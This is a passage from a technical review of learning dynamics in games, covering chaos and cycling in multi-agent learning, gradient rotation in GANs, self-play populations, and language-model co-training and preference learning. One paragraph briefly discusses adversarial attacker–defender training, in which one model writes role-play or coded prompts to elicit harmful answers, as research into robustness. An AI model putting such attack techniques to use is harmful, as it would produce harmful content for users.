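where p is the number of players and e ≈ 2.718. The payoffs are scaled so that a player's actions differ by a standard deviation of 1 when everyone else plays uniformly at random. At β = 0.05, two players must forget about 8% of their scores each round, five players 16% and ten players 25%.

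The evidence for chaos is weaker than the evidence for instability. Sanders and colleagues plot a run as chaotic if it had reached neither a fixed point nor a cycle by the end. They report that Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most cases, but they do not show these results. Their findings also cover only one family of learning rules. By contrast, the simple random rule described in the previous section reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large random games that have one.

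Galla and Farmer (2011) found cycles and chaos in two-player games in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Adding players makes instability harder to avoid. In two-player zero-sum games, any memory loss makes learning stable in the limit of many actions, but with more players the loss must exceed a positive threshold.

### Exploration and sparse networks

In the random games, every player affects every other player. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied Q-learning agents who interact only with their neighbours in a network. Their exploration rate T plays the same role as α/β and makes agents try actions that currently look inferior. If every pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game, learning converges to a unique outcome when every agent's exploration rate satisfies

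T > δρ

Here δ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide and is zero if each pair plays a zero-sum game. The number ρ measures how densely the network connects the agents. In a ring, ρ is 2 however many agents there are, but if all N agents interact with each other, ρ is N − 1. In simulations of sparse networks, learning converged with as many as 200 agents.

The guarantee can require a lot of exploration. Suppose agents in a ring each earn 1 for each neighbour they match and lose 1 for each they don't. Then δ is 4, so T must exceed 8. At T = 8, an agent chooses Heads only 62% of the time even when both neighbours always do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less exploration may also work.

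Memory loss doesn't stop learners from overreacting. In the two-road game with identical roads, adding memory loss α lowers the stability limit from a = 8 to a = 8 − 4α. But *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) cites work in which memory loss prevents chaos in such games under certain conditions. A system can therefore avoid chaos without reaching equilibrium.

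### Averages that survive chaos

In the two-road game, the average share of drivers on road 1 always converges to b, even when the daily share is chaotic. The reason is similar to that in Matching Pennies. Each day, ln(x/(1 − x)) changes by −a(x − b). Chotibut and colleagues showed that this logarithm stays bounded, so the average deviation from b must approach zero. Metaxas and Sapsis found that averages still converge to equilibrium when drivers also learn a shared estimate of the risk of a rare disruption on one road.

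Each road's average cost therefore equals its equilibrium cost, but drivers pay more than that because most of them use a road on the days when it is crowded. If V is the long-run average of (x − b)², then the average regret per day is N · V, and the average total cost divided by its minimum is

1 + V / [b(1 − b)]

For b = 0.4, drivers' total travel time is 35% above the minimum at a = 10 and 61% above it at a = 14. With identical roads and a = 20, it is 97% above the minimum. The average traffic on each road still matches the equilibrium, so checking only those averages would miss the extra travel time.

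### Predicting the long-run distribution

Calculating V in a chaotic system requires knowing how often each value of x occurs. An invariant measure is a probability distribution that stays the same when the update is applied to x. A natural invariant measure also describes the long-run frequencies of x from typical starting points in some region. For those starting points, the long-run average of any continuous quantity equals its average under this distribution.

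In July 2026, Bielawski and colleagues applied this idea to the two-road game and showed how natural invariant measures determine the long-run averages of payoffs, social cost and regret, even when daily choices are chaotic. At values close to a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875, the chaotic choices follow a single smooth distribution, meaning one that does not concentrate on isolated points. An analyst could estimate this distribution from a histogram of a long simulation and use it to calculate the average cost and regret.

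The starting point can still matter. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found two stable cycles, one of four days and one of six:

| Cycle | Shares on road 1 | Average share | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | 4.5%, 99.7%, 0.0%, 50.5% | 38.7% | 69% |
| Six days | 95.6%, 0.0%, 15.9%, 98.6%, 0.0%, 21.9% | 38.7% | 75% |

The two cycles have the same average traffic but different costs. For other values of b at a = 26, a stable cycle coexists with chaos. At some value of a between 27 and 27.01, two separate chaotic patterns coexist, each with its own distribution. Forecasting cost or regret then requires knowing which pattern the starting point leads to.

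The method also requires accurate values of a and b, because a small change in either can replace chaos with a stable cycle. For a simpler family of equations, mathematicians have proved that almost every parameter value gives either a stable cycle or a smooth invariant distribution. Bielawski and colleagues expect something similar in the two-road game but have not proved it.

Bielawski and colleagues' results cover only two strategies, where a single number describes the whole population. With more strategies, an invariant measure may be concentrated on a fractal set, and they leave open whether an efficient method can estimate its properties.

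## Does the split carry over to neural networks trained by gradient descent?

The split carries over only partly. At any setting of the weights, the joint gradient of several networks has a potential-like component and a rotating component. But this local split depends on how the networks are parametrised, and it does not generally divide the game into a potential game and a harmonic game. Researchers have measured rotation in small image-generating networks, but seldom in large ones.

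### From payoff tables to gradients

A neural network's strategy is its list of weights. Weights vary continuously, so there is no finite table of payoffs and no graph of gains to split. Each network is instead trained to reduce a number called its loss, using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.

Suppose network i controls the weights wᵢ, and its loss ℓᵢ depends on the weights w of all the networks. The joint gradient field collects each network's gradient of its own loss:

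ξ(w) = (∇₁ℓ₁, …, ∇ₙℓₙ)

Here ∇ᵢ means the derivatives with respect to network i's own weights. In simultaneous gradient descent, every network takes a step at the same time, so the new weights are w − ηξ(w).

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Its entry in row a and column b is the rate at which component a of ξ changes with weight b. With a single loss, J is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. J may not be symmetric when there are several losses, because entries (a, b) and (b, a) can be second derivatives of different losses.

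Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split this matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2

A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and simultaneous gradient descent is ordinary descent on one function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the branch of mechanics in which energy stays constant. In continuous time, half the squared length of ξ changes at the rate −ξᵀJξ, which equals −ξᵀSξ because the antisymmetric part cancels. In a Hamiltonian game this rate is zero, so the length of ξ stays constant and the gradients never shrink to zero unless they start there.

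### The smallest case

Let two players control one number each, x and y, with losses xy and −xy. The joint gradient is (y, −x), and J is purely antisymmetric. One step of simultaneous gradient descent gives

x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so play spirals away from the equilibrium at the origin. Play spirals the same way in Matching Pennies under the quadratic penalty, where the slopes are four times as steep, so the factor is 1 + 16η².

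Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), which Balduzzi and colleagues derived from the split, replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In this game Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the origin, so descending along it pulls play inwards. The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² + η² per step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, it shrinks by 18% per step instead of growing by 1%. Setting λ = η gives exactly the extra-gradient form of looking ahead, whose pull is proportional to η². A fixed λ makes the pull proportional to η, so it is much stronger when steps are small.

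Most games have both parts. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, tested losses of x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, which combine a weak pull towards the origin with strong rotation. The eigenvalues of J are 1 ± 10i. In general, an eigenvalue a + bi means that play approaches the resting point at rate a while turning at rate b, and gradient descent converges only if

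η < 2a/(a² + b²)

In this example the limit is about 0.02. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the squared distance, with λ = 0.1 for SGA.

| Learning rate | Gradient descent | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.032 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.82 |

Letcher and colleagues saw the same pattern at these learning rates. Gradient descent went from converging very slowly to diverging rapidly, while SGA began to overshoot only at 0.1.

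Letcher and colleagues proved that SGA converges to a stable resting point if it starts nearby and λ and the learning rate are small enough. With a larger λ, it can also converge to an unstable point. For example, if each player's loss is at a maximum at the origin and the rotation is strong, plain gradient descent correctly moves away from the origin, but the adjustment can pull the players back to it. Letcher and colleagues therefore added a test that chooses the sign of λ at each step.

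The adjustment takes about as much computation as two extra gradient calculations. It also uses derivatives of the other players' losses and can move a player in a direction that raises its own loss. A developer who trains all the networks together can accept both, but competing firms probably could not.

### Why this is not the finite-game split

Decomposing a finite game produces two whole games, whereas S and A describe ξ only near one point. Legacci and colleagues point out that ξ generally can't be written as the sum of the gradients of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

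The reason is that J must be the same at every point of a Hamiltonian game. Let T(a, b, c) be the second derivative of component a of ξ with respect to weights b and c. Exchanging b and c leaves T unchanged, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Exchanging a and b reverses the sign of T, because J is antisymmetric everywhere in a Hamiltonian game. Alternating these exchanges, three times each, restores the original order but reverses the sign, so T must be zero and J is constant. Adding a potential game does not change A, so a game in which A varies from point to point cannot be split into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

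*On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with payoffs xy and −xy − x³y. The nonzero entries of A have size 1 + 3x²/2, so the rotation gets stronger as x moves away from zero. Players who follow their gradients in continuous time still cycle forever, along curves where x²/2 + x⁴/4 + y²/2 is constant.

The local split also depends on the units of each loss and on the choice of parameters. Letcher and colleagues give the example of losses xy and 2xy, where A is not zero even though the two losses always rise and fall together. Halving the second player's loss or learning rate makes A zero. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the learning rate of each weight during training, so they keep changing the split.

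Matching Pennies is a Hamiltonian game when written in terms of p and q, the players' probabilities of choosing Heads, but not when written in terms of the scores a neural network would normally output. A network with score θ plays Heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). With scores as the parameters, S is zero only where at least one player chooses Heads exactly half the time. At p = q = 0.7, the diagonal entries of S are 0.067 and −0.067, while the nonzero entries of A have size 0.176. Gradient descent on the scores in continuous time still follows closed loops, along which 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) stays constant.

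Harmonic games need not be Hamiltonian, even when strategies are written as probabilities. Suppose three players each choose +1 or −1. Players 1 and 2 each earn the product of the three numbers, and player 3 loses twice that product. At every combination of choices, switching alone would change player 1's or player 2's payoff by 2 and player 3's by 4 in the opposite direction. These three changes sum to zero, so the game is harmonic. But players 1 and 2 have identical payoffs, so their part of J is symmetric and the game is not Hamiltonian.

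Some zero-sum games are potential games, not Hamiltonian ones. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the two players' losses are x² + y² and −(x² + y²). These add up to zero, but the game is a potential game because neither player's best move depends on the other's.

### Splitting the whole field

Letcher and colleagues left open how to connect their local split with the decomposition of finite games. Zhou and colleagues answered part of this question in 2024 by splitting the whole gradient field at once. They proved that the field divides into a potential part and what they call a vector potential part, whose divergence is zero. Divergence is the sum of J's diagonal entries, and when it is zero, continuous-time gradient learning preserves volume. Zhou and colleagues give two versions of the split because only one part can be exact in each.

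The vector potential part resembles a harmonic game in two ways. First, its trajectories are Poincaré recurrent if they stay within a bounded region. Second, at any local equilibrium, each player's loss must be flat to second order in each of its own weights, because the second derivatives add up to zero and none of them can be negative there.

Trajectories may not stay bounded, however. If two players both want to increase xy, the divergence is zero, but they move off to infinity from almost every starting point. This game is also a potential game, whereas a finite game can be both potential and harmonic only if its players have no incentives at all. The theorem avoids this overlap by requiring payoffs to fade away far from the origin, in the sense that the squares of the payoffs and of their derivatives have finite integrals. The losses xy and −xy don't meet this condition, and neural network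 losses usually don't either, so the theorem has little direct bearing on ordinary network training. For games that mix the potential and harmonic parts, Zhou and colleagues offer simulations but no convergence guarantees.

In finite games, the split carries over to the learning dynamics under the Shahshahani metric described earlier. With ordinary distances, following the payoff gradients in the space of mixed strategies preserves volume in every finite game, so volume preservation can't be used to tell whether learning will settle. Under the Shahshahani metric, following the gradients preserves volume only in harmonic games. Legacci and colleagues used this to show that the replicator field of any finite game is the sum of a gradient field and a volume-preserving field, which come from the potential and harmonic games in the original decomposition. But the metric measures distances between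 probability distributions, so the result does not carry over to network weights.

### Rotation in generative adversarial networks

The main test case for these ideas was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of a generator network, which turns random numbers into artificial data such as images, and a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish the artificial data from real examples.

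GANs were notoriously hard to train. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, traced the difficulty to eigenvalues of the Jacobian with a real part of zero or a large imaginary part. The limit on the learning rate given above is zero when a is zero and very small when b is large, which explains why both kinds of eigenvalue cause trouble.

Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN to imitate points from 16 clusters arranged in a square grid. Under simultaneous gradient descent, the generator produced only some of the clusters and later jumped from one to another, which Letcher and colleagues compare to cycling. With SGA, it learned all 16. In another test, the data varied equally in 75 directions. An ordinary GAN learned the variation in only one of them, while one trained with SGA approximately learned all 75.

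In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues looked for rotation in GANs trained on handwritten digits, small photographs or a simple artificial data set. They drew a straight line through weight space from the start of training to the best-performing weights, and measured the angle between this line and the joint gradient. If the weights were only attracted to the end point, the gradient would lie along the line and reverse direction at the end point. If the weights only rotated, the gradient would be at right angles to the line except very close to the end point. They found signs of rotation for both types of GAN loss on all three data sets, usually combined with attraction. The Jacobian's eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts.

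Yet the gradients were small at the end points, and most of those points were stable. Rotation can therefore make training difficult without making it cycle forever. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) supports this reading with a proof for two common GAN losses. Continuous-time training converges near an equilibrium where each network's loss curves upwards in its own weights, unless some directions rotate without any attraction. The speed of rotation doesn't affect the rate of this convergence, so much of the difficulty in practice comes from taking finite steps.

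### Settling away from equilibrium

Even when gradient learning settles, the result may not be an equilibrium. For networks, the usual target is a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can reduce its loss by making a small change to its own weights. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proved that gradient learners almost surely avoid some local equilibria and can be attracted to points that are not equilibria. They avoid those local equilibria both when they follow exact gradients from a random start and when they follow noisy gradients that are correct on average.

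Gradient descent can avoid a strict equilibrium even in a potential game. Suppose one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both have the loss x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy. The origin is a strict equilibrium because either player would raise its loss by moving alone. But the players can lower their shared loss by moving equal distances in opposite directions. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the difference x − y by 1 + η, so the players move away from the origin unless x and y start exactly equal.

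In a zero-sum game, gradient descent can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Let player 1's loss be −x²/2 + 2xy − y² and player 2's the negative of that. If y stays at zero, player 1 can reduce its loss by moving x in either direction, so the origin is not an equilibrium. But if x rises, player 2 raises y in response, and the term 2xy then pushes x back down. The eigenvalues of J have a real part of 1/2, and both players settle at the origin if the learning rate is below 1/2.

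The type of game determines which failures can occur. In a two-player zero-sum game, the interactions between the players cancel out of S, so every equilibrium where each loss curves upwards in the player's own weights attracts nearby play. In a potential game, J is symmetric, so any point where all its eigenvalues are positive is a local equilibrium. General games can have both failures. Mazumdar and colleagues also tested linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark in which several agents steer a shared system. In many of these games, gradient learning avoided a global Nash equilibrium.

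Berard and colleagues found that real GANs can settle at stable points that are not equilibria. At the end points they examined, the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a local minimum, so some changes to its weights would have lowered the loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The generators still produced good images, so missing the equilibrium may not matter to a developer who wants only the images. It can matter for agents that will face new opponents, because an agent may be stable only as long as its training partner keeps responding in the same way.

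### Evidence from larger and newer systems

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly measure rotation in the training of large networks, and there appear to be none for large language models trained against one another. A full Jacobian for a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers have to estimate a few eigenvalues or use indicators that take less computation, such as the angle of the gradient.

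*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) still uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to analyse convergence near equilibrium, but only in a theoretical argument about its training method. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025), which develops a method related to SGA that needs less computation, estimates eigenvalues from GAN training. It first compresses the dynamics into fewer dimensions, so the estimates could miss rotation in the discarded directions.

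For agents that learn by trial and error, the evidence is indirect. In *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) attribute part of the field's trouble reproducing results to rotation. They tested a method that regularly moves the weights partway back to a saved copy. If the weights have rotated a quarter of the way around a circle since the copy was saved, moving them halfway back in a straight line halves their squared distance from the centre. The method brought agents closer to equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors and Matching Pennies, and improved teamwork in a simulated chase between predators and prey. But moving back towards saved weights also smooths random noise, so the improvement in the chase does not show that rotation caused the original problem.

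## Do self-play and population training cycle in practice?

In experiments on simple games, self-play and small populations of agents do cycle, and a large enough pool of varied opponents usually stops the cycling. Studies of language models that train one another mostly report test scores, from which we can't tell whether the models' strategies are cycling.

### Splitting a table of match results

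Developers often monitor self-play by saving copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during training and playing them against each other. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any table of such results splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent v has a rating f(v), and v beats w by f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel.

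An agent's rating is its average margin against everyone in the table, including a zero for playing itself. Suppose checkpoint A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The ratings are

f(A) = (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3

f(B) = (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0

f(C) = (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3

Subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves the cyclic part.

| Match | Result | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
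|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The cyclic part makes up 49/57 of the table's squared size, or 86%. The ratings place A above C, although C beats A.

If C is the oldest checkpoint and A the newest, each checkpoint appears to improve because it beats the one before it by 3, but A loses to C. An agent that trains only to beat A could therefore end up playing like C again.

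This is the potential–harmonic split in another form. In the corresponding game, two players each pick a checkpoint and receive its winning margin over the other's. If player 1 picks v and player 2 picks w, player 1 earns f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w), where c is the cyclic part. Player 1 cannot affect f(w), so that term is nonstrategic. The rating f(v) depends only on player 1's own choice, so it belongs to the potential part, and c is the harmonic part. The harmonic share of this game is 92%, higher than 86% because half of the transitive part, by squared size, is nonstrategic.

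The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, assumes that results are transitive. It gives the probability that v beats w as

1 / (1 + exp(−(f(v) − f(w))))

up to a choice of scale. This is equivalent to a purely transitive table if each margin is the logarithm of the odds of winning. If the margins in the example are log-odds, A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. The best-fitting Elo ratings are about 0.30, 0 and −0.30. They predict that A will win 65% of its games against C, but A wins only 27%.

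A poor Elo fit does not prove a cycle exists. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, showed that Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.95. In one game against each opponent, player 1 wins 1.10 games on average and player 2 wins 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins, so it puts player 2 first even though player 1 is favored against both opponents.

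### Training against more than the latest opponent

Plain self-play trains each new agent against the latest one. This suits a transitive game because the opponent improves along with the learner. Against a much weaker fixed opponent, the learner would win almost every game whatever it changed, so it would learn little. In a game with cycles, however, beating the latest agent doesn't guarantee beating earlier ones.

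The simplest remedy is to include past versions among the opponents. Fictitious self-play does this by applying fictitious play to trained agents. In round k, each player trains an approximate best response to its opponent's average strategy and mixes that response into its own average with a weight of 1/(k + 1) (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025, *DiffFP*).

Karthikeyan and Pant identify persistent cycles as a risk of ordinary self-play. They tested their version on simulated racing and pursuit-style games and measured low exploitability. With neural networks, the measured value is only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might find a weakness the test opponent missed.

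Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, chooses opponents by solving a small game between the existing agents. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues call the response to the Nash works as follows:

1. Play all the agents in the population against each other and record the results.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks an agent from the table.
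3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from this equilibrium.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

The equilibrium over the three checkpoints plays A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7, whereas fictitious self-play would weight them equally. No mixture of A, B and C can beat this equilibrium, so any agent that beats it must add a new strategy to the population.

Agents that learn together can also become so dependent on their training partners that they do badly with anyone else. In the 2017 paper, PSRO greatly reduced this problem in coordination games where each agent saw only part of the situation.

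Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant, the rectified Nash response, which is meant to keep the population varied by training each agent in the equilibrium only against the agents it beats or ties with. In the example, A would train against B, B against C, and C against A. If Rock instead trained against Paper, which beats it, Rock would become more like Scissors, and the population would become less varied.

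"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" compared the methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and try to win the most areas, and on a continuous game of the same type. It scored two populations against each other by the result when each plays its best mixture of agents against the other. Rectified PSRO did best in both games. Ordinary PSRO and PSRO with uniform weighting performed about equally well, and self-play did worst.

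But this comparison counted only the final self-play agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent from self-play, it slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and uniform weighting in Blotto, though it remained last in the other game. Self-play's weakness in Blotto therefore came mainly from discarding old agents rather than from training bad ones.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained using a league of opponents. Bertrand and colleagues recount that its developers found self-play more prone to forgetting in StarCraft II, and had agents play all previous members of the league to avoid cycles. The league also contained exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the other agents instead of being strong all round. Saved copies of agents stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep beating strategies that had worked against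 them before.

### Cycles at different levels of skill

Almost any rich game contains enormous cycles, but a training run may never encounter them. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that these cycles exist by constructing strategies that use their early moves as a code. Each strategy signals an identity number, reads its opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose according to a shared table, which can contain any cycle.

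In Tic-Tac-Toe, the players can exchange enough information this way to produce any table of results among 47 strategies. In Go, they can exchange at least 1,000 bits before the outcome is decided, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies often lose on purpose, so agents trained to win are unlikely to adopt them.

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles are widest at middling skill and narrow towards both extremes, like a spinning top. Beginners can have many styles that beat one another, while the strongest players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. Cycles are narrow at the lowest skill level because few strategies lose to everything.

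To test this, the team sampled about 1,000 agents per game. Most of the games were small, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead and used different random seeds, and some of them tried to lose. The team played the agents against each other and sorted them by a method called Nash clustering:

1. Find an equilibrium of the whole table, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several.
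2. Put every agent that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those agents and repeat with the rest.

A cluster's position measures skill, and its size measures how much cycling occurs at that skill level. The three checkpoints above would form one cluster. If A beat C instead, each checkpoint would form its own cluster.

The clusters were largest at intermediate skill in all the games that people play for enjoyment. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same pattern in human games from every year it examined, both with Nash clustering and by counting loops of three. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in online human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

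Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top because the best players have to mix over many ways of dividing their coins. Kuhn poker looked similar. Hidden information and simultaneous moves can therefore keep cycles wide even among strong agents.

The StarCraft II result is harder to interpret because its 900 agents came from AlphaStar's own league. Later agents trained to beat earlier ones, which never trained against their successors. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this can make early agents look as if they were trying to lose, which would produce the narrow bottom of the spinning top regardless of StarCraft's actual structure.

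They also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game. Above a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the best strategy in almost all the experiments. In a purely cyclic game, no population was large enough, and in a purely transitive one, a single agent was enough.

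One theorem helps explain the critical size. Any new agent that beats every member of a population must belong to a better Nash cluster if the population contains a whole cluster, but may be another member of the same cycle if the population covers only part of one. An agent that starts by imitating skilled humans may need fewer opponents because it begins where the cycles are narrower.

### Language models that train against each other

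Language models can also train by playing games. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from 2025. In SPIRAL, two language-model agents play multi-turn zero-sum text games while training continuously updates the model. MARSHAL uses both competitive and cooperative games and assigns credit to each turn separately. Both systems improved at strategic tasks, and the skills carried over to other reasoning problems.

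Hao and colleagues say that this kind of self-play lets models converge towards optimal strategies, but the performance improvements they cite for the two systems don't establish convergence. A model could keep getting better at mathematics while its poker strategies cycled. To find out whether the strategies converge, researchers would have to play checkpoints against each other or train new opponents to exploit them.

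Digital Red Queen (2026) uses past opponents in the game Core War, where programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model writes the programs, and each new one competes against the earlier ones. As in AlphaStar's league, this makes it harder for a program to succeed by exploiting only the latest opponent.

In attacker–defender training, one model writes prompts to elicit harmful answers and another learns to resist them. Suppose the attacker can use role-play or coded text, and the defender can guard well against only one at a time. This is Matching Pennies, with the defender as the player who wins by matching. If the defender can guard against both at once, that is its best action whatever the attacker tries, and the cycle disappears.

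This argument shows only that cycling is possible. To check whether it happens, a developer could save early attacks and replay them against later defenders. If defenders repeatedly lose and regain their resistance to the same attacks, they may be cycling.

### Models that reward agreement

Some language models train together without competing. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026), two models answer the same questions several times. Each model earns a reward when its answer matches the other's most common answer, and no one supplies the correct answers.

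Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified model of training on one question. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. They change at the rates

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) φ(p_B)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) φ(p_A)

The factor q is positive between 0 and 1, and φ is positive above 1/2 and negative below it, so each model moves towards the answer that the other favours. As in the matching game, the starting value of p_A + p_B decides the outcome. Both models settle on the right answer if it is above 1 and on the wrong answer if it is below 1, so they don't cycle in either case.

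A model that rewards itself for agreeing with its most common answer learns the right answer only if its initial probability of answering correctly is above 1/2. Suppose model A starts at 0.9 and model B at 0.2. With self-rewards, B would settle on the wrong answer, but under Co-RL both learn the right one because their probabilities sum to more than 1. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, the sum is below 1 and both end up wrong, even though A would have been right on its own. Co-RL therefore helps when the models' strengths complement each other and the more accurate one is far enough above 1/2 to bring the sum above 1.

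The experiments measured collapse rather than cycling. One self-rewarding method deteriorated sharply late in training as it reinforced its own wrong majority answers. Two others produced increasingly long answers while their rewards became more uniform. Co-RL remained stable, and at the end of training both of its models scored about 22 percentage points higher than the first method on a mathematics test. The two models' most common answers still differed on 20% to 40% of questions, depending on the version, so they remained well short of the full agreement the simplified model predicts.

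With three models, Co-RL arranges them in a ring and rewards each one for matching the model before it. This adds a harmonic part that the two-model version lacks. If each model chooses only between a right and a wrong answer and earns 1 for a match, the harmonic share is one half. Training can still settle, because when all three models agree, any model that switches its answer loses its reward.

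### Preference training as a game

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward to each answer, then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The rewards are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo, so the rewards capture only the transitive part of people's preferences.

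Preferences in a population can be cyclic even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The rewards fitted to these preferences are all equal, so they don't show the cycle.

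Nash learning from human feedback sets up a two-player zero-sum game between models. Each model chooses an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a random user prefers that answer to the other model's. A model at equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. In the example, the game is Rock-Paper-Scissors, so the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, and ordinary no-regret training can circle this equilibrium.

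Some methods guarantee that the latest model converges. Cai and Zheng (2026) use one such method, COMAL, in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. Like R-NaD, it brings the model closer to equilibrium with every update. The starting model must give some probability to every answer the equilibrium uses, because COMAL cannot introduce answers the model never gives.

Cai and Zheng's main result, from January 2026, concerns models that offer each user several answers. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer X and 40% prefer Y. A model trained with Nash learning always gives X, because most users prefer it. Even if the model offers two answers, both are X, so 40% of users would still prefer a competing model that gives Y.

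To preserve variety, Cai and Zheng define a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one answer and wins if a user prefers it to the answers of all k others. They proved that this game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same model, and that k answers drawn from this model satisfy users at least as well as any single competing answer with probability at least

k / (k + 1)

The proof uses the symmetry of the game. When k + 1 identical models compete, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no other model can win more often than that against k copies. No method can guarantee a stronger limit in general.

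With the 60–40 split and k = 2, the equilibrium model gives X about 55% of the time. Two draws from it do at least as well as any single competitor for 88% of users, compared with 60% for two draws under Nash learning.

Finding this equilibrium by self-play is harder. For k = 1, the game is ordinary Nash learning, where methods such as COMAL are guaranteed to converge. For larger k, Cai and Zheng report that no-regret self-play in the multi-player game has no known general guarantee of convergence. They proved that if simultaneous gradient ascent converges, it reaches a symmetric equilibrium, but it might not converge. A developer can also store every past model, pick one at random for each question and draw k answers from it. The shortfall from k/(k + 1) is then at most the average regret.

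Cai and Zheng avoid storing past models by replacing the multi-player game with a two-player one in which one side draws k answers and the other draws one. For a broad class of preferences, this game has the structure that COMAL needs, and a single model can play both sides during training. The latest model then converges to a model with the same k/(k + 1) guarantee. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and they leave tests on large language models to future work.

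### Telling cycles from forgetting, collapse and noise

If a new checkpoint loses to an old one, cycling is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | What is happening | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Each strategy that beats the latest one is open to an older one | Play all checkpoints against each other and see whether old strategies keep returning |
| Forgetting | The agent has lost a skill that it could have kept | Train the agent against old and new opponents together and see whether it can beat them all |
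| Collapse | The agent's behaviour has narrowed and does not recover | Track the variety of its behaviour and its score on a fixed outside test |
| Noise | The match results are partly luck | Repeat the matches with new random seeds |

The test for forgetting is more informative when training produces one agent that can beat A, B and C, because this shows that the loop between them was avoidable. If training fails to produce such an agent, the game may have a real cycle, the training may have been too short, or the network may have been too small.

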